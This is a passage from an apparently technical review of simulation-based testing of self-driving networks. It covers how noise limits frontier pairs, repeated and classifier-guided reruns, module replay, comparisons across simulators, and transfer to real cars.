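| 10% | 90% | 75% | 86% |

The stricter rule removes nearly all the false pairs and keeps most of the clear ones. It also rejects the 40–60 pair, which narrowly straddles a border.

More repeats can't fix that last case, because noise limits how close the two states in a reliable pair can be. If a lane margin varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the average margin has to fall from about 0.13 m to −0.13 m for the chance of failure to rise from 10% to 90%. Two states whose average margins differ by less than 0.26 m therefore can't form a 10–90 pair. With a noisy simulator the border is a band, and a tester has to say which failure rate marks its edge. The choice matters for safety, since a state from which the car crashes once in ten runs passes a majority vote but would still worry most engineers.

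GenBo's repeats remove some false pairs, but they don't recover a genuine pair that happens to give two passes on the first attempt, because GenBo never runs that pair again.

Running every simulation ten times would increase DeepJanus's time on driving from 60 hours to 600. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test's score will vary noticeably between runs, with F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.96. When they reran a test only for as long as the classifiers labelled it flaky, they needed between 3,600 and 4,400 simulations instead of 10,000. The search found more extreme scores than with single runs, but less extreme ones than with ten runs of every test.

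When the driving system consists of separate modules, a tester can also replay one of them. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded the messages between modules during full simulations and rebuilt the inputs to the planning module, which chooses the car's path. The replays detected the same 658 collision failures every time and cut the time needed to reproduce a failure by 44% to 78%. A replay is useful to a developer fixing a failure, but it can't show how often the full simulation would have produced that failure, and a frontier pair depends on that frequency. The method also doesn't apply to DAVE-2, which has no separate planning module.

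### Other simulators and real cars

Even if a pair gives consistent results over many repeats, those results may still reflect the simulator as much as the network. One check is to run the same search on the same system in a different simulator, as *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) did for a pedestrian detector. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) cites several studies in which results differed between simulators. It describes a method that runs a test generator separately on two simulators and compares the resulting feature maps, on the reasoning that a test is more trustworthy where the simulators agree.

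That reasoning suits a search for clear failures better than a search for pairs. Suppose a network fails on bends tighter than 16 m in one simulator and tighter than 18 m in another. A search in the first simulator returns a pair at 15.9 and 16.1 m, but the network fails on both roads in the second. A search in the second returns a pair at 17.9 and 18.1 m, but the network passes on both roads in the first. Each pair is accurate for its own simulator, yet a rule requiring the simulators to agree discards both. The tightest pair on which they agree has one bend just under 16 m and the other just over 18 m, and its width shows how far the choice of simulator moves the border.

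Evidence from physical cars is limited and mostly comes from small ones. Stocco and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that found 60% transferability between virtual and physical testing. In their own study, they used a neural network to translate 31 recorded drives on the real track into simulator-style images. For networks trained on real images, steering errors on the real and translated images did not differ significantly in 17 drives for Autumn and 24 for Chauffeur, and the remaining differences were small. This suggests that the look of the images needn't be the main obstacle, at least for one car on one track at about 5 km/h. The comparison leaves out tyres, brakes and steering delays, which affect where a moving car ends up.

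With GenBo's approach, a tester can try many starting states on one real track instead of building a new road for every test. Setting up those states is harder on a track than in a simulator, where a tester can simply place a car at 27 km/h in the middle of a bend. On a track, somebody has to drive the car there and hand over control at the right speed, position and angle. The two states in a GenBo pair differ by at most 0.4 m, 3 km/h and 7.2 degrees, so the handover would have to be more precise than that to keep the two tests distinct.
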